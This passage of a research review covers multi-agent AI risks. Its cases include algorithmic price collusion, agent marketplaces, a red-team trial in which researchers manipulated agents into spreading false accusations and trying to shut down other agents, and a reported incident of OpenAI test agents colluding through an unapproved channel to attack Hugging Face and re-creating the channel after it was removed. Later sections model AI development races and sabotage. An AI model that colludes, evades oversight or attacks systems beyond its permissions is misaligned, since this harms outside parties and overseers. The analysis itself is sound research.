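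Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations adopted the programs, which would be consistent with the programs needing time to learn. The stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price rise. Quick matching removes most of the reward for undercutting. Suppose two stations each earn 100 a day at a high price, and one can take all the other's customers by charging slightly less. It gains almost 100 if the rival takes a day to respond, but only about 4 if the rival responds within an hour.

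This is strong evidence that the software softened competition, but the researchers saw only prices, not the programs. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company they name. They also could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same supplier's program or different programs that had each learned to avoid a price war.

### Rents and shared software

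Many American landlords used software from the same company, RealPage, that recommends rents. Renters and the US government accused RealPage of basing those recommendations on confidential data from competing landlords.

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) studied large apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019 and found that pricing software helped landlords respond to the market. During the 2008 to 2010 recession, buildings that used the software charged lower rents than similar buildings and had fewer empty flats. During the recovery, they charged more and had more empty flats.

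Calder-Wang and Kim compared neighbourhoods to look for coordination. If the software only helped landlords respond to the market, its users' rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more buildings adopt it. Landlords who coordinate would instead charge more and accept more empty flats. Users of each program did have higher rents and lower occupancy where more buildings used it, but higher costs in those neighbourhoods could have produced the same pattern.

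They therefore built a model of renters' choices in ten cities and tested whether the rents were better explained by landlords maximising their joint profit or by each maximising its own. For both leading programs, the data favoured joint profit, but only among landlords using the same program. After RealPage bought the rival program in 2017, the test for full coordination among all the merged company's clients was inconclusive.

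Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination raised rents by an average of $25 a month in about 4.2 million flats in 2019. A White House estimate from 2024 was $70, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis*. The size of the effect is uncertain, and so is its cause. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* that pooled data can change rents even if every landlord acts alone, because each knows more about the market. They propose checking whether rents are higher than better information could explain.

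The lawsuits have not settled the question either. RealPage reached a settlement with the Justice Department in November 2025 without admitting liability. According to Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up*, it accepted a court-appointed monitor and agreed not to market programs that use competitors' sensitive data that is less than a year old or concerns active leases. In October 2026, a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million between renters and landlords (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* adds that the 41 landlords deny wrongdoing and that the renters' case against RealPage itself continues.

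The Justice Department argues that landlords can break competition law by using shared pricing software even if they never contact each other. But American appeals courts disagree about when using such software is illegal, according to Crowell's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*. California, New York, Connecticut and New Jersey have passed their own laws on it.

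A ban on sharing confidential data would do little about the German petrol stations, because their prices are public. Clark and Ershov note that most countries' competition laws target explicit agreements, so a company that adopts pricing software on its own does not break these laws, even if the programs learn to keep prices high.

### Agents that traded for real people

Language models have also begun to bargain over real goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an agent with a $100 budget then negotiated for them without consulting them again. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. In total, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

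Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, in which nobody carried out the deals. In two of these, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. Because the assignment was random, the comparison can show cause and effect in a way that the pricing studies cannot.

People with Opus agents made about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large, since the median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

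The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus agents at 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred what their Opus agent had traded and 11 preferred what their Haiku agent had traded, a split that could easily be chance. Competition may therefore not weed out bad agents. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection among models, they assumed that users would switch to the ones that earned more, but users can do that only if they can tell which models those are.

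The market worked well partly because the conditions were easy. The traders were volunteers from one office who would have to see each other afterwards, and all their agents were versions of Claude. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive, and companies might use agents with very different incentives.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested agents under much harsher conditions. In February 2026, they gave each of six agents an email account, long-term memory, access to a group chat and almost complete control of its own virtual machine. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them fail.

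Most of the failures involved a person manipulating one agent, but several spread between agents. One researcher persuaded an agent to adopt rules that the researcher could later change. The agent then followed some harmful rules the researcher added, including an instruction to try to shut down other agents. It also shared the rules with another agent without being asked. In a test shortly after the two weeks, a researcher posing as an agent's owner got the agent to send everyone on its mailing list a false accusation against an invented person.

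The agents also helped each other. One taught another how to download research papers, and the two worked out why the method failed on the second agent's machine. In another case, one agent warned another that a researcher's requests looked like manipulation. The second agent agreed to refuse such requests in future, but Shapira and colleagues found no record of this decision in its memory files, so it might not have kept to it.

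Agreement between agents could be misleading. A researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying a thief had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents rightly suspected a trick, but they checked by asking that chat account whether it was genuine. If the story had been true, the thief would have answered. Each agent then took the other's agreement as further evidence, although both had relied on the same check.

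Shapira and colleagues looked for what could go wrong and did not estimate how often it would. They also let several people use the same agent, against the software's own security advice. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents usually asked for instructions even when told to act independently. The trial is therefore better evidence about weaknesses in agents that strangers can reach than about what agents do without human direction.

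### Moltbook

Far more agents appeared on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. They seemed to found a religion and write manifestos against humanity, which some observers took as a sign that agents had begun to organise themselves.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to check whether people were behind them. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, but a person can prompt an agent at any time. For each agent with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. About 15% of the agents scored below 0.5, which is regular enough to suggest that they ran by themselves, and 55% scored above 1, which is irregular enough to suggest that people intervened. None of the six most famous episodes began with a clearly independent agent.

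The timing test is indirect, because an agent may post irregularly for technical reasons and a person may prompt an agent on a schedule. Li also looked at what the agents posted and who owned them, and neither was related to the timing. A security failure had also allowed people to post as any agent, which is another reason to doubt that the agents acted alone.

This makes other findings about the site hard to interpret. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents responded to social rewards and enforced their communities' norms. That would be important evidence for reputation as a mechanism if the agents did it independently, but some of the norms may have come from the agents' owners.

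Moltbook also offered little opportunity for reciprocity. Li found that about 94% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and that agents rarely returned each other's attention. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) followed the site for eight months and found that discussions grew wider but hardly any deeper. The number of weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 and then fell by more than 90%.

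### An attack by agents under test

In July 2026, many OpenAI agents under test coordinated through an unapproved channel and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This was collusion, because OpenAI had meant the agents to work independently.

Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August, argues that the agents behaved worse because they were in a group. Some agents justified continuing the attack by pointing out that others were already taking part. They also used techniques that other agents had shared, and might have failed without those techniques. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction made them more willing to defer to the group.

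Anderson also warns that many agents could go wrong at the same time if they share a model or a working environment, even if none of them has a lasting hidden goal. He expects groups that escape control to form around ambitious goals, because an agent that cannot succeed alone has the most reason to recruit others. He considers the incident mixed evidence for this, since the agents did seek each other out mainly after getting stuck, but they wanted only the answers to their tests.

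His caveats are substantial. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less inclined to refuse hacking tasks. It is unclear how much safety training the models had received, and outside investigations were still under way when he wrote. Agents were unlikely to find the channel unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that joined may have been the worst-behaved to begin with, and the group may have changed them less than it seems. Distinguishing the group's influence from this selection effect would require comparing similar agents with and without the channel.

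The problem has affected Anthropic as well as OpenAI. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that copies of Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs, though Anderson considers that case less serious.

### How often do agents fail?

None of these cases gives a failure rate, because nobody knows how many groups of agents worked together without trouble. Companies have little reason to report that their agents shared a database all year and nothing happened, and an agent that talks another out of a bad decision may leave no trace.

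Failures also go unreported, especially successful collusion. OpenAI once removed the agents' channel without realising what it was, and the agents later set up another. Petrol stations or agents that keep prices high without exchanging messages leave even less evidence.

The German study largely avoided this problem because the law requires every station to report its prices, whether or not anything is wrong. Researchers could compare adopters with thousands of other stations. There is no comparable record of ordinary dealings between AI agents. If one were created, agents could use it to monitor their rivals, as petrol stations can with the price data.

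### Identifiers, records and liability

The Cooperative AI Foundation based its *New Memo* (2026) on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The memo's remedies include incident reports, standard identifiers for agents, registries of models, tests of how agents interact, continuous monitoring that can contain a problem automatically, and incentives such as liability and insurance. These are mostly still proposals, and the parts that do exist are incomplete.

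An identifier would show which agent took an action and who is responsible for it. Without one, an agent with a bad reputation can return under a new name. About 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and the site could not check who was behind an account. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher took control of an agent by using its owner's name in a new private chat. Shapira and colleagues report that in February 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, named agent identity and authorisation as priorities for new standards, but they question whether current agents could support such standards.

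Some deployed agents already keep crude records of each other's conduct. Moltbook's agents vote on each other's posts, and at least one kept a list of "arrests". One of Shapira's agents was on that list for supposedly stealing a password, but it had actually wiped its own email software at the request of the person who had sent it the password. A false entry like this could make other agents refuse to deal with an innocent agent.

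Arbitration would let the accused agent's owner challenge the entry, but it is not among the memo's five areas for action. An arbitrator would need reliable identifiers and logs to establish what happened, and the power to correct the record or order compensation. In Anthropic's experiment with agents rewriting the same program, some agents asked a person to settle their dispute. This works only if someone with authority over all of the agents is available.

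Liability law is more developed for pricing software than for agents. The rent cases show that American law can hold companies responsible for how they use a shared program, though the limits are disputed. Anthropic says that legal frameworks for agents that buy and sell on people's behalf do not exist yet. Shapira and colleagues point out that when an agent does damage at a stranger's request, the blame could fall on the stranger, the agent's owner, the developer of the agent software or the company that trained the model.

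Developers run only a few interaction tests. Anderson found just two examples in the safety reports that companies publish with new models: a set of basic tests for Claude Opus 5 and the Vending-Bench Arena contest. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test pricing programs in simulated markets and flag any that punish rivals for cutting prices. Such a test would have to run long enough, since margins at the German stations took about a year to start rising.

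## Mathematical models of the race between AI developers

In a race between AI developers, each company benefits from moving faster, but doing so raises a risk that some or all of them bear. Mathematical models of such a race show which assumptions predict recklessness and which predict restraint.

### Cutting corners to finish first

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model that later researchers have extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

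A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds. When *e*, called enmity, is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. When it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

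*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety if this number is above 1. With *e* and *μ* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises it to 80%. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about what happens if it does. Halving the enmity would make two teams completely safe, because beating the rival would be worth only half as much.

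Knowledge can make the race more dangerous. With *e* at 1 and *μ* at 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes when the race is close. Suppose the leading team is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is also its chance of success. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader sets *s* = Δ/*e*. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader accepts an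 80% chance of disaster to stay in front.

In some cases, though, more information reduces the risk. If *e* is 0.5 and *μ* is 1, two teams that know both teams' capabilities cause a disaster 42% of the time, compared with 56% when each knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when capability matters far more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. With *e* at 1 and *μ* at 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because the most capable of five teams is seldom weak.

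### When a small lead does not guarantee victory

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

where e here is the mathematical constant and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. When *m* is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning. When *m* is 50, the same lead gives 99%.

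This changes the conclusion about secrecy. States that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut corners if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, where each state knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. In one case they computed, with high enmity, private knowledge becomes safer when *m* reaches 6, at which point a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Private knowledge is still never safer than no state knowing any capabilities, including its own.

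They illustrate the danger of private information with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example fits the model, but the researchers chose it as an illustration, and it can't show that the model's mechanism caused the build-up.

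In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safer. They find that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state does not use the risky technology until it has caught up.

### Pledges and penalties

Evolutionary models use selection among strategies, as in replicator dynamics, instead of assuming that developers calculate their best strategy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) uses such a model to interpret a laboratory race. In each round, a developer advances 1 step by working safely or 1.5 steps by working unsafely. Unsafe work also brings a larger immediate payoff, but it adds to the chance of a setback if the developer wins or ties.

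The model has four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that respond to the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other starting unsafe. When selection strongly favours higher earners, the always-unsafe strategy does best if the maximum chance of a setback is 10%. The responsive strategy that starts unsafe does best at 60%, and the one that starts safe does best at 90%.

A fine for unsafe work would resemble this setback, since both fall on the developer that took the risk. Judging by the model, light penalties would change little, and moderate ones might still leave developers starting out unsafely. If two responsive developers copy each other's last move and start the same way, safe or unsafe, they stay that way. A voluntary pledge could therefore keep them safe by persuading both to start safe, but it would have no effect on a developer that is always unsafe unless breaking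 it carried a penalty. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier evolutionary models, several by Han and others, in which incentives and regulation also changed how common unsafe development became.

### A race against a moving safety threshold

Pacing means limiting the speed of AI development so that safety work can keep up. After company leaders called for pacing in September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh asked when firms that care only about profit would pace themselves without government intervention (*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, 2026).

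Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is its total progress so far, and the higher of the two capabilities is the frontier. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, meaning a chance per unit of time that a disaster permanently ends their profits. The hazard can grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

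A firm's profit rises at rate *α* per unit of its own capability and falls at a smaller rate *β* per unit of its rival's. Each firm's profit therefore grows at rate *α* − *β* when both race, and at *g*(*α* − *β*) when both pace at speed *g*.

### When pacing pays both firms more

Suppose the firms are tied exactly at the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant *λ*. Income that grows at rate *x* and is discounted at rate *r* is worth 1/(*r* − *x*) times its current level. A constant chance of losing everything works like extra discounting, so the values per unit of current profit are:

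- both pace forever: 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))
- both race forever: 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*))

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger:

*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*) ≤ *r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)

The discount rate cancels, which leaves

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

The right-hand side is the growth that the firms give up by pacing. If time is measured in years, *g* is 0.5, *α* is 0.06 and *β* is 0.02, profits grow by 4% a year under racing and 2% under pacing. Pacing therefore pays both firms at least as much when the hazard is 2% a year or more. With a discount rate of 10%, the values in years of current profit are:

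| Hazard while racing | Both race | Both pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| 2% a year | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 5% a year | 9.1 | 12.5 |

If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, the same condition applies to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

The firms in this calculation lose only their future profits in a disaster. At a 1% annual risk of disaster, both prefer racing, although the risk adds up to 63% over a century. Everyone else might strongly prefer that they pace. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also counted the losses to society.

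### When pacing is an equilibrium

The payoff comparison does not determine what the firms will do, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Fudenberg and Koh therefore examine two pairs of strategies separately. Under the racing strategies, both firms always develop at full speed. Under the pacing strategies, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader chooses the best time to stop and wait. Tied firms race up to the threshold and then advance with it. If they are already above it, they pause, unless they are so far above it that waiting is not worthwhile.

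The solution they use is a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's strategy depends only on the current capabilities and threshold and remains its best reply from any starting point. They prove that there are three regions:

- **Only racing:** If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has firms that are tied at the threshold pacing forever.
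- **Both:** From there up to (1 − *g*)*α*, the racing strategies and the pacing strategies are both equilibria.
- **Only pacing:** Above (1 − *g*)*α*, the pacing strategies are an equilibrium and the racing strategies are not.

With the same numbers as before, the boundaries are 2% and 3% a year. The lower boundary coincides with the payoff condition because either firm can get at least the value of joint racing by racing alone. The frontier then moves just as it would if both raced, so the risk is the same, and the firm's rival can't be further ahead than in a joint race. A firm will therefore abandon pacing if joint racing is worth more.

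A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − *g*)*α*, or 3 percentage points of profit growth, which sets the upper boundary. If the rival slowed down too, the leader would get back (1 − *g*)*β*, or 1 point, because the rival's progress would hurt it less. At a hazard between 2% and 3%, slowing down is thus worthwhile only if the rival does the same, as in a stag hunt. Above 3%, a leader gains by staying at the threshold for a while even if the rival is certain to keep racing.

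A leader that slows down loses its lead. If it is at the threshold, one year of full-speed work ahead of a rival, and slows to half speed while the rival continues at full speed, the rival catches up in two years.

Pacing strategies also don't guarantee safety if the firms start too far above the threshold. With a hazard of 5% a year and a discount rate of 10%, the formulas imply that tied firms would pause for up to 5.9 years to let safety catch up. If they would have to wait longer, they race forever, even though a 5% hazard is well within the range where pacing is the only equilibrium.

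Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because it reduces the growth that firms have to give up. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the boundaries to 0.8% and 1.2%. A higher hazard also favours pacing, and so does greater patience when the hazard rises with distance. At low risk, pacing can still fail even if the firms can respond to each other's whole history. With a hazard of 1% and a discount rate of 10%, every subgame-perfect equilibrium that starts from a tie at the threshold is a permanent race.

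These results assume that both firms know the hazard and the threshold. In the example, one percentage point separates the region where only racing is an equilibrium from the region where only pacing is. Real developers could easily disagree by more than that, and a firm that believes the hazard is 1% has no reason to join a firm that believes it is 5% in pacing. The model also takes the speed of safety research as given, whereas real developers can increase it by spending more.

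### Why hidden models make pacing harder

In the analysis so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, AI companies often have internal models more capable than those they have released. Fudenberg and Koh account for this gap by assuming that an AI model becomes visible, earns profits and creates risk only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag *L*.

A firm that secretly stops pacing can now race for the whole lag before its rival notices, building a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival can't close this gap even by racing at full speed, so the cheating firm earns higher profits until a disaster happens. A longer lag increases both the lead and the incentive to cheat.

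In the middle region, with the hazard always below the upper boundary, pacing can be a Nash equilibrium only if the lag is below a certain length. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 10%, the longest sustainable lag is about 16 months when the hazard is 2.1% a year and more than eight years when it is 2.5%. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when pacing is only slightly better than racing. If the hazard is below 2%, pacing is not an equilibrium at any lag, while from 3% upwards it can be one at any lag. Joint racing is a Nash equilibrium at every lag.

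Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by letting outside evaluators such as METR work inside the company. Their model may understate the case for this because they assume AI systems are harmless until deployed, whereas the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested.

### Firms that stop for good

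In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analysed two firms that can stop advancing the frontier but never restart. Only advancing the frontier creates risk in their model, so if both firms stop, they keep their profits and face no further danger.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where further progress would not be worth the risk even if its rival stood still. A firm that stops at this point knows that its rival will see it and stop too. Because stopping is permanent, the rival doesn't have to worry that the first firm will start again.

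Slow detection can remove the limit, because if firms take too long to learn that a rival has stopped, the rival loses ground while the danger continues. Racing until disaster can then become an equilibrium. But the delay may have to be very long. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where racing firms would hit disaster after one unit of time on average, the average delay would have to exceed 15 units.

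Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. Faster detection then makes stopping first more attractive, since a reasonable rival will soon follow. But it also means a firm loses less by racing until it sees its rival stop, and if both firms wait for this, neither stops.

At one level of trust in the same example, the firms can agree to stop at the same moment if the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units. When the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below about 0.6 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse, even though a large one would make them better. In the model with hidden deployment lags, by contrast, neither firm doubts that the other is rational, and a shorter lag only makes pacing easier.

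### Why the models disagree

The models differ in who suffers from a disaster, what rivals can see, and whether developers can change course:

| Model | Who bears the disaster | What rivals see | Stopping and restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | All teams | Nothing, or everyone's capability | Impossible, since each team chooses once |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | The unsafe developer | Each other's moves | Possible every round |
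| *Racing to Ruin* | Both firms | Stops, at once or after a delay | Stopping is permanent |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Both firms | All progress, at once or after a lag | Possible at any time |

If a disaster would hurt only the developer that caused it, the prospect of a worse disaster should make that developer more careful. The effect is harder to predict when everyone would suffer, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that developers then race as if the danger didn't exist, however large it is. The argument applies when someone will soon build a dangerous AI and a catastrophe would harm every developer equally, whoever builds it. Coming second then gives a developer no protection, so only the prize for coming first affects its decision to race.

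If a developer's restraint changes the chance of catastrophe, the harm from catastrophe no longer cancels out when the developer compares racing with restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a leader that slows down holds the frontier back until its rival catches up, and the rival may then slow down as well. The models therefore differ in whether they assume that slowing down delays the danger or only lets another developer create it. The more pessimistic assumption seems more realistic when many developers are close together and can't observe each other. The assumption that slowing down delays the danger is more plausible when there are two clear leaders that can observe each other.

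Developers' incentives also depend on how bad losing control would be compared with losing the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause, and allows the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence to exceed the benefit of winning. If it does, a moratorium can be in the states' own interest. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, disaster is also the worst outcome (at maximum enmity, a rival's success is equally bad), yet teams still take risks. Those teams choose only once, so they can't respond to each other's restraint.

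### Sabotage as a substitute for agreement

In the pacing model, rivals can punish a firm that breaks away only by racing against it, so the firm keeps the lead it built in secret. A rival that could destroy this lead would have a much stronger threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes something similar for states, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that bids for sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres.

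Deterrence of this kind needs no treaty or trust in the other side's promises. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests it may emerge by default, and cites past sabotage of the Nazi German, Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes. It adds that stable deterrence would require each side to be able to see and sabotage what the other is doing.

Critics doubt that states could do either well enough. The AI Frontiers commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that it would be unclear which activity crosses the line and who carried out an attack. A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack.

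*Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a model, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. The threat of delay may also be too weak to deter a state that expects to gain enough from dominance. If a state would gain 100 times as much from dominance as it would lose if its project were sabotaged, it would still gain on average by trying unless sabotage succeeded at least 99% of the time. MIRI concludes that the threat would have to include wider attacks, which are more likely to lead to war.

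Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, argue that a state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses roughly as much as it would lose to the sabotage, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. It can slow the project, force the state to spend money on protection, and steer it away from the most dangerous methods, such as letting AI systems do AI research without human involvement. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

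They also reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation, because sabotage would happen before the rival succeeds and would work even if nobody could prove who did it. They think the line does not have to be exact, since the United States has not specified which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. This is weak evidence that vague lines are enough, because rivals may have had other reasons to hold back, and a small advance in AI research is harder to recognise than a blackout.

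The threat may become less stable over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better security could make covert sabotage impossible, leaving only the threat of missile attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation, but data centres left exposed to rivals may also be exposed to thieves and terrorists.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily. An earlier line would also delay some of the benefits of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a path towards inspections and other ways to verify what each side is doing. The more stable forms of their proposal include verification and enforcement, so rivals would still have to negotiate much of what a formal agreement requires.

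## Experiments that put people and models in a race

Researchers can study how people behave in a race by paying them to play a simplified version. Fernández Domingos and Han did this with the race from their evolutionary model.

### The race

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched them in pairs. Each participant played a company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. They also earned points in each round, A's first:

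| | B plays safe | B plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **A plays unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each.

Players who won or tied the race after making unsafe moves risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was the share of a player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a player who had been unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. Losers faced no risk of a setback and kept their points from each round.

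### What self-interested players should do

Suppose each player has to decide at the start whether to be always safe or always unsafe. If *p* is the maximum risk, the expected totals over nine rounds are:

- both safe: 50 + 9 × 1 = 59
- both unsafe: (1 − *p*)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − *p*)
- unsafe against a safe rival: (1 − *p*)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − *p*)
- safe against an unsafe rival: 9 × 0.6 = 5.4

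If B is safe, A does at least as well by being safe when 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − *p*), which means *p* is at least about 0.515. If B is unsafe, A does at least as well by being unsafe when 68(1 − *p*) ≥ 5.4, which means *p* is at most about 0.921. So mutual racing is the only equilibrium when *p* is below 0.515, both mutual racing and mutual safety are equilibria between 0.515 and 0.921, and mutual safety is the only equilibrium above 0.921.

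When the maximum risk is 10%, racing isn't a failure to cooperate, because two racers have an expected score of 61.2 points each, compared with 59 for two safe players. Mutual safety gives a higher expected score only when the maximum risk is above about 13%.

The 60% and 90% levels both fall in the middle range, where the game resembles a stag hunt, but they require very different amounts of trust. At 60%, A should play safe only if it thinks there is at least a 68% chance that B will. At 90%, a 3% chance is enough.

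Players could also react to each other, which makes always playing safe a poor strategy. A rival can make one unsafe move, stay half a step ahead and take the prize at little risk. In a nine-round race at the 90% level, the rival earns about 99 points on average this way. A player who starts safe and then copies the rival's last move would catch up.

At the 90% level, copying also works well against a rival who always races. The copier falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there, so it never risks a setback. It expects 16.6 points, compared with 6.8 for racing neck and neck. At the 60% level, racing neck and neck is worth 27.2 points, so copying scores lower. Among the four strategies in Fernández Domingos and Han's model, the only equilibria at 60% have both players racing throughout, while the only one at 90% has both starting safe and copying each other.

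### What people did

People were no more careful when the risk was 90% than when it was 60%. From the second round on, participants played unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% risk and 56.4% of the time at 90%. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had publicly registered their prediction that participants would be more careful at the higher risk.

The researchers had also predicted that people's attitudes to risk would affect how often they played unsafe. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. This choice did not predict how they raced.

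The researchers added the 10% level later, and participants at that level played unsafe 64.0% of the time. The difference from the other two levels was barely significant, and the groups were not alike. About 69% of the participants at the 10% level were from South Africa, compared with 23% at the 60% level. After the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference was no longer significant.

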